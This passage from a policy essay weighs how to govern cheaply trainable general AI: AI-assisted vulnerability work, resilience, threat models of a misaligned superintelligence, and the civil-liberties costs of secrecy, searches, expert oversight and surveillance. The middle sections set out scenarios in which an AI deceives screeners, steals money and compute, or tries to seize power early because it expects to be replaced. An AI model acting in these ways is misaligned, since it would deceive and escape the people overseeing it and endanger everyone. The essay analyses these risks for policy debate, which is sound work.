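By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The low damage doesn't show whether it had, because the alarm may have persuaded many organisations to update in time. Defenders were also lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit.

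AI helped defenders find the fault much more than it helped them repair it. The PHP Foundation uses AI to check and group incoming reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every fix. AI-assisted research has also brought the team many more reports, including over 100 since July that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. As with the cryptographic weaknesses, an attacker with an equally good model could have found the same fault. If rival models are only 90 days behind, a repair that takes 71 days leaves everyone else very little time to install it.

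Attacks are also getting cheaper. A researcher used an OpenAI model to build a way to break into WordPress, the popular website software, in just over ten hours for about $25, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT*. Brokers reportedly pay up to $500,000 for that kind of attack.

### The argument for resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They think that how quickly people and organisations change will determine how fast AI affects society, and that there is therefore time to reform institutions.

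Resilience also avoids some of the drawbacks of stricter controls. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues against measures such as restricting which models companies may release, and proposes ways to improve resilience without them. It also discusses why governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience. PHP, for example, was neglected even though most of the world's websites depended on it. Few developers understood the relevant code well enough to repair it, and they had many other responsibilities.

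The expectation of slow change is less reassuring when it comes to attackers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, observes that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals have reason to be careful, since one widely used tool for predicting sepsis missed two-thirds of cases. A criminal doesn't need to validate a tool before using it. Defenders of hospitals and power grids may therefore adopt AI more slowly than attackers do.

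### Defence against a misaligned superintelligence

Byrnes thinks this kind of preparation would fail against the AI he expects. DNA screening closes one route to a pathogen, but a superintelligence could look for others or deceive the screeners. In *Foom & Doom 1* he discusses AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's hope that well-behaved AIs will use up the opportunities a dangerous one would need to gain power, such as unsecured chips, untapped ways to make money and people who are easy to manipulate. Byrnes replies that a much more capable AI would find opportunities that weaker ones had missed, so five years of widespread, mediocre general AI would not make the world safe from a later superintelligence.

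Byrnes made a fuller case in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). Destroying things is often easier than protecting them. An AI that ignores the law can also steal money and computers, while a helpful AI has owners who want it to act legally and in ways they understand. He argued that hostile AIs could wipe out humanity and then rebuild the industry they needed with very little preparation.

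*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that even human-level AIs could defeat humanity, because large numbers of them working together could have more resources than we do. A group with 16 chips could not run nearly that many copies, so its AI would first have to get hold of other people's computers. Better computer security would make that harder, at least for an AI of roughly human ability.

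A misaligned AI might also reveal itself early. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that an AI expecting its developer to replace it within months might try to seize power while it was still weak, since waiting would mean certain defeat. A failed attempt would warn everyone else. This is plausible for language models, which companies replace often. It is less likely to help if a brain-like system can go from unimpressive to superintelligent in one training run, as Byrnes thinks possible.

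The disagreement is mostly about how far ahead the dangerous AI would be. The PHP case can't resolve it, because attackers and defenders probably had tools of fairly similar strength. Pilz and colleagues, who favour preparation, accept that it may not be enough against AI that nobody can control. If companies' own strongest models were uncontrollable too, they could not rely on them for defence. Even if every leading company refused to deploy such models, cheaper training would eventually let someone else build one. Pilz and colleagues therefore suggest that governments prepare ways to restrict them, including moratoria on particular areas of research.

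Others would use AI itself to stop the spread. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* expresses the hope that whoever first has a general AI that follows instructions will use it to enforce a worldwide moratorium on building more. Byrnes considers a similar case where one AI secures or destroys the world's data-centre chips and then deletes itself. An AI able to do that could also take over the world, so everyone's safety would depend on its developers having got its motives right.

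## What would these measures cost in civil liberties?

Preparing for harm restricts almost nobody except some buyers of DNA, who have to identify themselves. Most other ways of governing general AI restrict someone, and they affect more people as training gets cheaper. Few people own a rack of data-centre chips, but many own gaming computers, and anyone can have an idea about how to train AI. Controls on AI that is cheap to train would therefore extend to research papers, homes and private conversations, which democracies protect much more strongly than the chip trade.

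### From chips to people and ideas

A limit on large chip clusters mostly affects companies and institutions. Inspectors can enforce it by counting chips, without asking what the owners think or say. American courts normally uphold a regulation on the sale of goods if it has any rational basis.

Oversight of experts would cover thousands or tens of thousands of people, and inspectors would have to ask them what they are working on and with whom. A ban on an algorithm would apply to anyone who might read, teach or improve it. If one gaming card were enough for training, a government could reliably enforce the ban only by inspecting people's own computers, and manufacturers ship tens of millions of graphics cards a year.

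MIRI's draft treaty would not monitor consumer computers, but Scher and colleagues concede that it creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk". They think the risk is smaller than on the current path, where governments could use more capable AI for mass surveillance, propaganda and repression. This comparison is fair for a treaty that mainly requires counting chips, but it would be much less convincing if enforcing the treaty required mass surveillance.

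### Blocking publication

American courts are especially reluctant to allow orders that forbid publication in advance, known as prior restraints. In 1971 the Supreme Court applied a "heavy presumption" against them when it let two newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American policy in Vietnam.

Eight years later the government did win an order blocking *The Progressive* magazine's article on the hydrogen bomb. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the federal district court in western Wisconsin accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because making the weapon takes a large industry. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. He reasoned that wrongly blocking it would seriously damage press freedom, but people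 could later repair that damage, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war, which nobody could undo.

The government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on this reasoning. The article appeared in November 1979, according to the Free Speech Center's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

Warren's argument would be stronger for an algorithm that people could use in a basement, but the evidence of danger would be weaker. People knew in 1979 what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas nobody has trained a dangerous general AI on a small computer. Warren also saw no reason the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy, but outside researchers would need the details of a learning algorithm to judge whether it was dangerous and work out how to make it safer.

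Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to treat the enforcement of secrecy rules for AI research as a prior restraint. The government would then have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage, and they know of no case in which a speculative risk, even of extinction, met that test. Their doubt carries some weight because Scher co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty and favours such restrictions.

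They are more optimistic about licences for releasing finished models. Courts accept some licensing of speech if the standards are clear, decisions are quick, a judge can review them, and the government has to justify a refusal. A research licence would probably have trouble meeting the requirement for clear standards, because the draft treaty restricts work that would "materially advance" superintelligence, and scientists often can't tell in advance whether their work would.

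### Code as speech

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him publish the program or a paper describing it, so he sued. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. It then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the dispute ended without a new ruling. The *Bernstein* opinion therefore has no legal force, although other courts often cite it.

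*Junger v. Daley* (2000) has legal force in four Midwestern and Southern states. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for a course. The appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but said judges should also consider what the code does. A year later, another court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but still upheld an order against distributing it.

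Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, concludes from these cases that code is sometimes speech and sometimes only a tool. Rozenshtein quotes the legal scholar Orin Kerr's objection to *Junger* that handing someone a padlock is also an excellent way to explain how it works, so almost everything would count as speech if that were enough.

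Rozenshtein argues that model weights are tools. They consist of billions of numbers that even an expert can't read, and people share them mainly so that computers can run the model. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) likewise treats distributing weights as conduct, as do Mark and Scher. An essay in Lawfare favors more protection for language models, arguing that rules on them should face strict scrutiny. Under that test, a law must be narrowly designed to serve a compelling public interest.

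Courts have resolved very little of this. The first American court to consider whether a chatbot's answers are speech said it was "not prepared" to decide, and the parties then settled (Lyons 2026, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*). Even disclosure requirements are in dispute. In March 2026 a judge refused to block a California law that makes developers describe their training data, but warned that the developer xAI might eventually win its free-speech challenge (Institute for Law & AI).

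If most of these scholars are right, the government could probably restrict today's most dangerous models, which are files of weights. It would have a harder time if training took little compute, because the dangerous thing would then be a short, readable algorithm, perhaps in an academic paper, and the First Amendment protects that kind of code best.

### The freedom to do research

European law protects science more explicitly. Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights says that scientific research shall be free of constraint and that governments shall respect academic freedom. In 2020, the EU's highest court ruled that Hungary had violated this article with a law that drove the Central European University out of Budapest. Governments may still limit these freedoms by law if the limits are proportionate and leave the core of the freedoms intact. Britain's licensing of embryo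 research shows that a strict system can survive for decades in a country with strong protections for science.

A dispute over bird flu research shows how European courts might treat a dangerous paper. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing an experiment that had made the H5N1 virus spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence within days. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the requirement was lawful, because Fouchier already had the licence.

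The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights commits governments that ratify it to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". China ratified the covenant in 2001. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it. The covenant allows legal limits that promote the general welfare in a democratic society, so a narrow ban on demonstrably dangerous experiments could comply. A ban on simulating the cortex would be harder to defend while nobody can say which simulations are dangerous.

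### Searches of homes and computers

The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant to search a home, and a judge can issue one only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. Since 2014 police have also generally needed a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest.

Two US court cases bear on the search for AI in private homes. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), agents pointed a thermal camera at a house in Oregon to detect heat from lamps used to grow cannabis. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a search and needed a warrant, even though the agents stayed outside. Looking for the heat of a computer would presumably need one too. In 2018 an appeals court held that a city in Illinois was also conducting a search by collecting electricity readings from homes every 15 minutes. The court allowed the practice because the city used the data to run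 its grid, but suggested that it might decide differently if prosecutors had access to the data.

Businesses have less protection from searches than homes do. Inspectors can enter some closely regulated businesses, such as gun dealers, without a warrant. A law could probably put large AI developers in the same category and give inspectors regular access to their code, but it could not easily extend that access to a neuroscientist's laptop.

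Some of the 28 measures in Scher's catalogue would intrude on private life without a search. In a sting operation, for example, undercover officers would invite researchers to join a fake secret project. This could catch people who were already looking for a secret project to join, but it could also draw in people who would never have looked.

### Screening conversations with AI

American law requires internet companies to report images of child sexual abuse that they find, but not to search for them. Companies search voluntarily. In 2016 an appeals court found that the organisation that receives these reports was part of the government, or acting as its agent, when it opened a man's emails, so the Fourth Amendment applied. A law that forced AI companies to screen every conversation for restricted research might make them government agents too, and so bring their screening under the Fourth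 Amendment.

Courts have traditionally given people little protection for records they hand to a company. The US Supreme Court made an exception in 2018 for long-term phone location records, because they reveal so much about a person's life. Conversations with a chatbot can reveal more, but the Court has not ruled on them. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in 2021 that governments may intercept communications in bulk, but found Britain's system unlawful, partly because no independent body had to authorise the interception.

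Once a company keeps conversations, others will want access to them. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. None of those users was accused of anything, and the order stayed in force until September.

### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage. By December 2021 *MIT Technology Review* had counted 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90% of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Many of the others concerned academics who had allegedly failed to disclose Chinese jobs or grants on official forms. Courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants, though many cases were unfinished and some defendants were abroad.

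Some of the cases were strong. A jury convicted Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal jet-engine technology. Prosecutors did much worse in the cases against academics. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was the first to go on trial. An FBI agent admitted in court to having used false information about Hu, whom agents had watched for almost two years. The jury couldn't agree, and a judge acquitted Hu in September 2021. Prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of MIT a year after arresting him. An appeals court threw out the last conviction of Franklin Tao of the University of Kansas only in 2024.

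The department ended the programme in February 2022. Its national security chief denied that prosecutors were biased, but accepted that grouping the cases by country had made people think they were.

Scientists also lost their jobs without a trial. The National Institutes of Health asked universities to investigate 246 researchers, most of them Asian, for undisclosed foreign ties. According to *Science*, 103 had lost their jobs by 2023.

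The effects spread well beyond the people under investigation. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent in 2021 and 2022. Of these, 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers, 61% had thought about leaving the country, and 45% of those who had won federal grants now avoided applying for them. Frightened people may have been more likely to answer. But the researchers also found that departures of Chinese-born scientists rose by about 75% after the initiative began, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and Chinese recruitment probably explain part of the increase.

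Many leading AI researchers come from China. A programme to oversee AI experts that treated these researchers as suspects could drive away many of the people it was meant to watch.

### Cold War security hearings

The United States made the same mistake with Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. In 1950 officials withdrew his security clearance over alleged communist ties. They kept him under restrictions for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the country's missile development.

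J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, lost his security clearance in 1954. The panel that heard his case found him loyal but voted two to one against him. The FBI had listened to his conversations with his lawyers, and the lawyers could not see all the evidence. The government annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

Ordinary employees faced similar procedures. Between 1947 and 1956 the government screened about five million federal workers for loyalty. An estimated 2,700 lost their jobs and 12,000 resigned. Many never learned who had accused them. William Greene, an engineer, lost his career because of secret statements. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled for him because neither Congress nor the president had authorised such a procedure. Since 1988, however, courts have generally declined to review whether an official was right to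 refuse someone a clearance.

Security clearances normally apply to people who handle classified information, but two anonymous sources told Reuters in 2026 that the NSA was considering clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies. If Congress ever required clearances for research on learning algorithms, an official could end a researcher's career on secret evidence, and a court might not examine whether that evidence was sound.

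### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The strongest argument for accepting such costs comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published in 2019. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For a black ball that is cheap and easy to use, the argument runs as follows:

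1. If technology keeps developing, somebody will eventually discover a cheap way for small groups to cause mass destruction.
2. Among billions of people, a few would use it even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual".
3. Governments can't reliably keep the discovery secret, remove common materials, deter such people or change all their minds.
4. Only policing that stops almost every attempt beforehand would protect civilisation, and this requires watching everyone closely.
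5. Every country has to take part, because a single attacker in an unmonitored one might be enough.
6. The system would take years to build, but the warning might last only hours or days. Governments may therefore need it before the discovery.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He pictures the necessary policing as a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI monitors the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Encryption would offer no protection, because the cameras could see what people typed.

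Critics often take this as a recommendation, but Bostrom told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He leaves open whether a black ball exists and whether surveillance would do more good than harm. But he thinks the possibility of a black ball gives us a reason to build the capacity for surveillance, and that this reason gets stronger as a black ball becomes more likely.

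General AI trained on a gaming card, like Bostrom's example, would be cheap, hard to detect and potentially catastrophic. But a researcher who thought the warnings were wrong could train a dangerous system without wanting to hurt anyone, so there might be far more people to stop than the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom's argument, however, supports suppressing only activities that a very large majority strongly disapproves of. AI research isn't one of them, at least for now, and a government that suppressed it would have to override people with honest scientific reasons to disagree.

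### Replies to Bostrom

Some critics think better defences would make surveillance unnecessary. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* proposes vaccines, masks and stronger immune systems as alternatives for biological threats. Readers of the essay replied that ordinary defences can't stop a "black ball" technology by definition, and that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defence has to be in place everywhere. The reply is logically sound, but it means that anyone arguing for surveillance must first show that defences would fail. That is doubtful for pandemics but more plausible for a hostile superintelligence, if Byrnes is right about the latter.

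The essay's more serious objection is that a government with total surveillance could stay rich and powerful without preventing disasters, and might even cause one to keep its position. Bostrom acknowledges the danger of "turnkey totalitarianism", where a later government could turn a system built for emergencies against its citizens. He also warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. The Panopticon would be a particularly strange defence against dangerous AI, since it would give an AI access to almost everything people do and a way to send armed officers after them.

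Surveillance could also make more people dangerous. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that totalitarian rule turns some of its victims into people who want to destroy civilisation. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. Bostrom treats the number of dangerous people as roughly fixed, but repression could increase it, though a novel isn't evidence of how often this happens. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance and avoid the dangerous ones. For learning algorithms, that has the same problem as licensing, because nobody knows which theory of the cortex is right.

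The case for worldwide surveillance depends heavily on how likely it is to lead to tyranny. Suppose a cheap technology has a 10% chance of devastating civilisation, and surveillance would cut that to 5%. If surveillance also has a 5% chance of producing a permanent tyranny, and we consider that equally bad, it has no net benefit. Nobody knows these numbers, but a system that gives one authority such complete control could easily carry that much risk.

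### Comparing the measures

The entries on errors and reversibility are rough judgements, except for the two figures, which come from the earlier examples of classifiers and intelligence tests.

| Measure | Who is watched | What is forbidden | Likely errors | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on large chip clusters | Companies and institutions | Unapproved clusters and training runs | Few, because inspectors can count chips | Good |
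| Secrecy | Inventors and anyone they tell | Sharing a method | Many, if officials judge unproven ideas | Fair, though lost years of research don't return |
| Research licensing | Laboratories and start-ups | Unapproved experiments | Many for early research | Fair |
| Oversight of experts | Thousands of people, or tens of thousands | Restricted work, perhaps travel | Many, especially if nationality counts as evidence | Poor for those who lose careers or emigrate |
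| Screening AI conversations | Almost everyone who uses commercial AI | Requests for help with restricted work | 4 million false alarms a day, at one error per 1,000 messages | Fair, but stored conversations remain |
| Intelligence searches | Anyone who resembles a suspect | Secret projects | 22 innocent groups for each real project after one test | Good for a mistaken inquiry, none for a military strike |
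| Rules on use, and liability | Companies that sell or use AI | Unsafe uses | Fewer, because courts can examine actual harm | Good |
| Preparation for harm | Mainly buyers of DNA and laboratory equipment | Very little | Few | Good |
| Monitoring home computers | Nearly everyone | Unapproved training at home | Very many, because real projects would be rare | Poor, because later governments inherit the system |

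The measures that restrict civil liberties least are also the easiest to reverse, so governments can try them without much evidence of danger. Governments need much better evidence to justify overseeing experts or monitoring homes, because these measures may keep harming people long after a government admits they were a mistake.

### Have safeguards worked?

The usual safeguard for a search is a warrant from an independent judge. A special court has issued such orders for secret intelligence work inside the United States since the late 1970s. From 1979 to 2012 it rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications. The judges also had some applications changed, and officials withdrew others, so the few rejections don't prove that the court approved everything put in front of it. But the court normally hears only the government's side. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant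 errors or omissions in the applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The inspector general then checked 25 other applications against their supporting files and found apparent errors in all of them, although the department later judged very few to be important.

Privacy protections are often weaker when the government searches data it already holds. Section 702, a surveillance law, lets American agencies collect foreigners' messages without individual warrants, including those they exchange with Americans. The FBI made up to 3.4 million searches for Americans' information in this data in the year to November 2021. Some improper searches concerned protesters and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Oversight reduced the abuse, but only years after it began. After the FBI tightened its rules, searches for Americans' information fell to about 57,000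 in 2023.

A machine could check private files and show people only the suspicious ones. Fewer people would then read private files, but a mistake can still do serious harm to the person affected. In 2021 Google's software flagged photographs that a father in San Francisco had taken of his sick son for a doctor. A human reviewer didn't correct the mistake, and Google reported the father to the authorities. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account. AI research would be harder to classify than photographs, so any such system needs a quick way to appeal to someone who can overrule it.

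Bostrom suggests designing surveillance so that several independent parties have to agree before anyone can use it, and so that officials see only the information they need. Software could enforce much of this, but these safeguards would protect people less if one government controlled all the parties.

**Sunset clauses.** An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a law. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire in 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It repeatedly renewed another, which the NSA used to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Edward Snowden revealed this bulk collection in 2013, and an official oversight board then found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, and the provision lapsed in 2020. The expiry dates helped mainly after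 the leak, once legislators knew what they were renewing.

Narrow definitions can keep a power from spreading to new uses. Britain's surveillance law of 2000 was broad enough to let local councils watch people to prevent any crime. In 2008 the council in Poole followed a family for three weeks to check whether they lived in the catchment area of their child's school. A tribunal ruled this unlawful two years later, and Parliament then required councils to get a magistrate's approval. But a definition of restricted AI research narrow enough to protect neuroscientists might miss the dangerous algorithm.

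Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI want governments to prepare for AI emergencies by building expertise and gathering information, without taking broad new powers yet. Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, supports the plan in his newsletter *Import AI 456* but doubts that modest powers would stay modest, because a motivated government can stretch a law further than its drafters imagined. The researchers also propose that governments use only AI systems that follow the law. If AI replaced police and analysts, this could preserve an older safeguard, the ability of officials to refuse illegal orders.

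Secrecy would weaken most of these protections in cases about a learning algorithm. Mark and Scher explain that officials often avoid prosecuting leaks because a trial might reveal more secrets, and discipline people administratively instead. An accused researcher would then lose the chance Anming Hu had to question an FBI agent in open court. American judges can already let lawyers with security clearances examine secret evidence and let juries see a summary of it. A law against dangerous algorithms would need a similar procedure, with independent experts who could tell the court whether the algorithm was dangerous.
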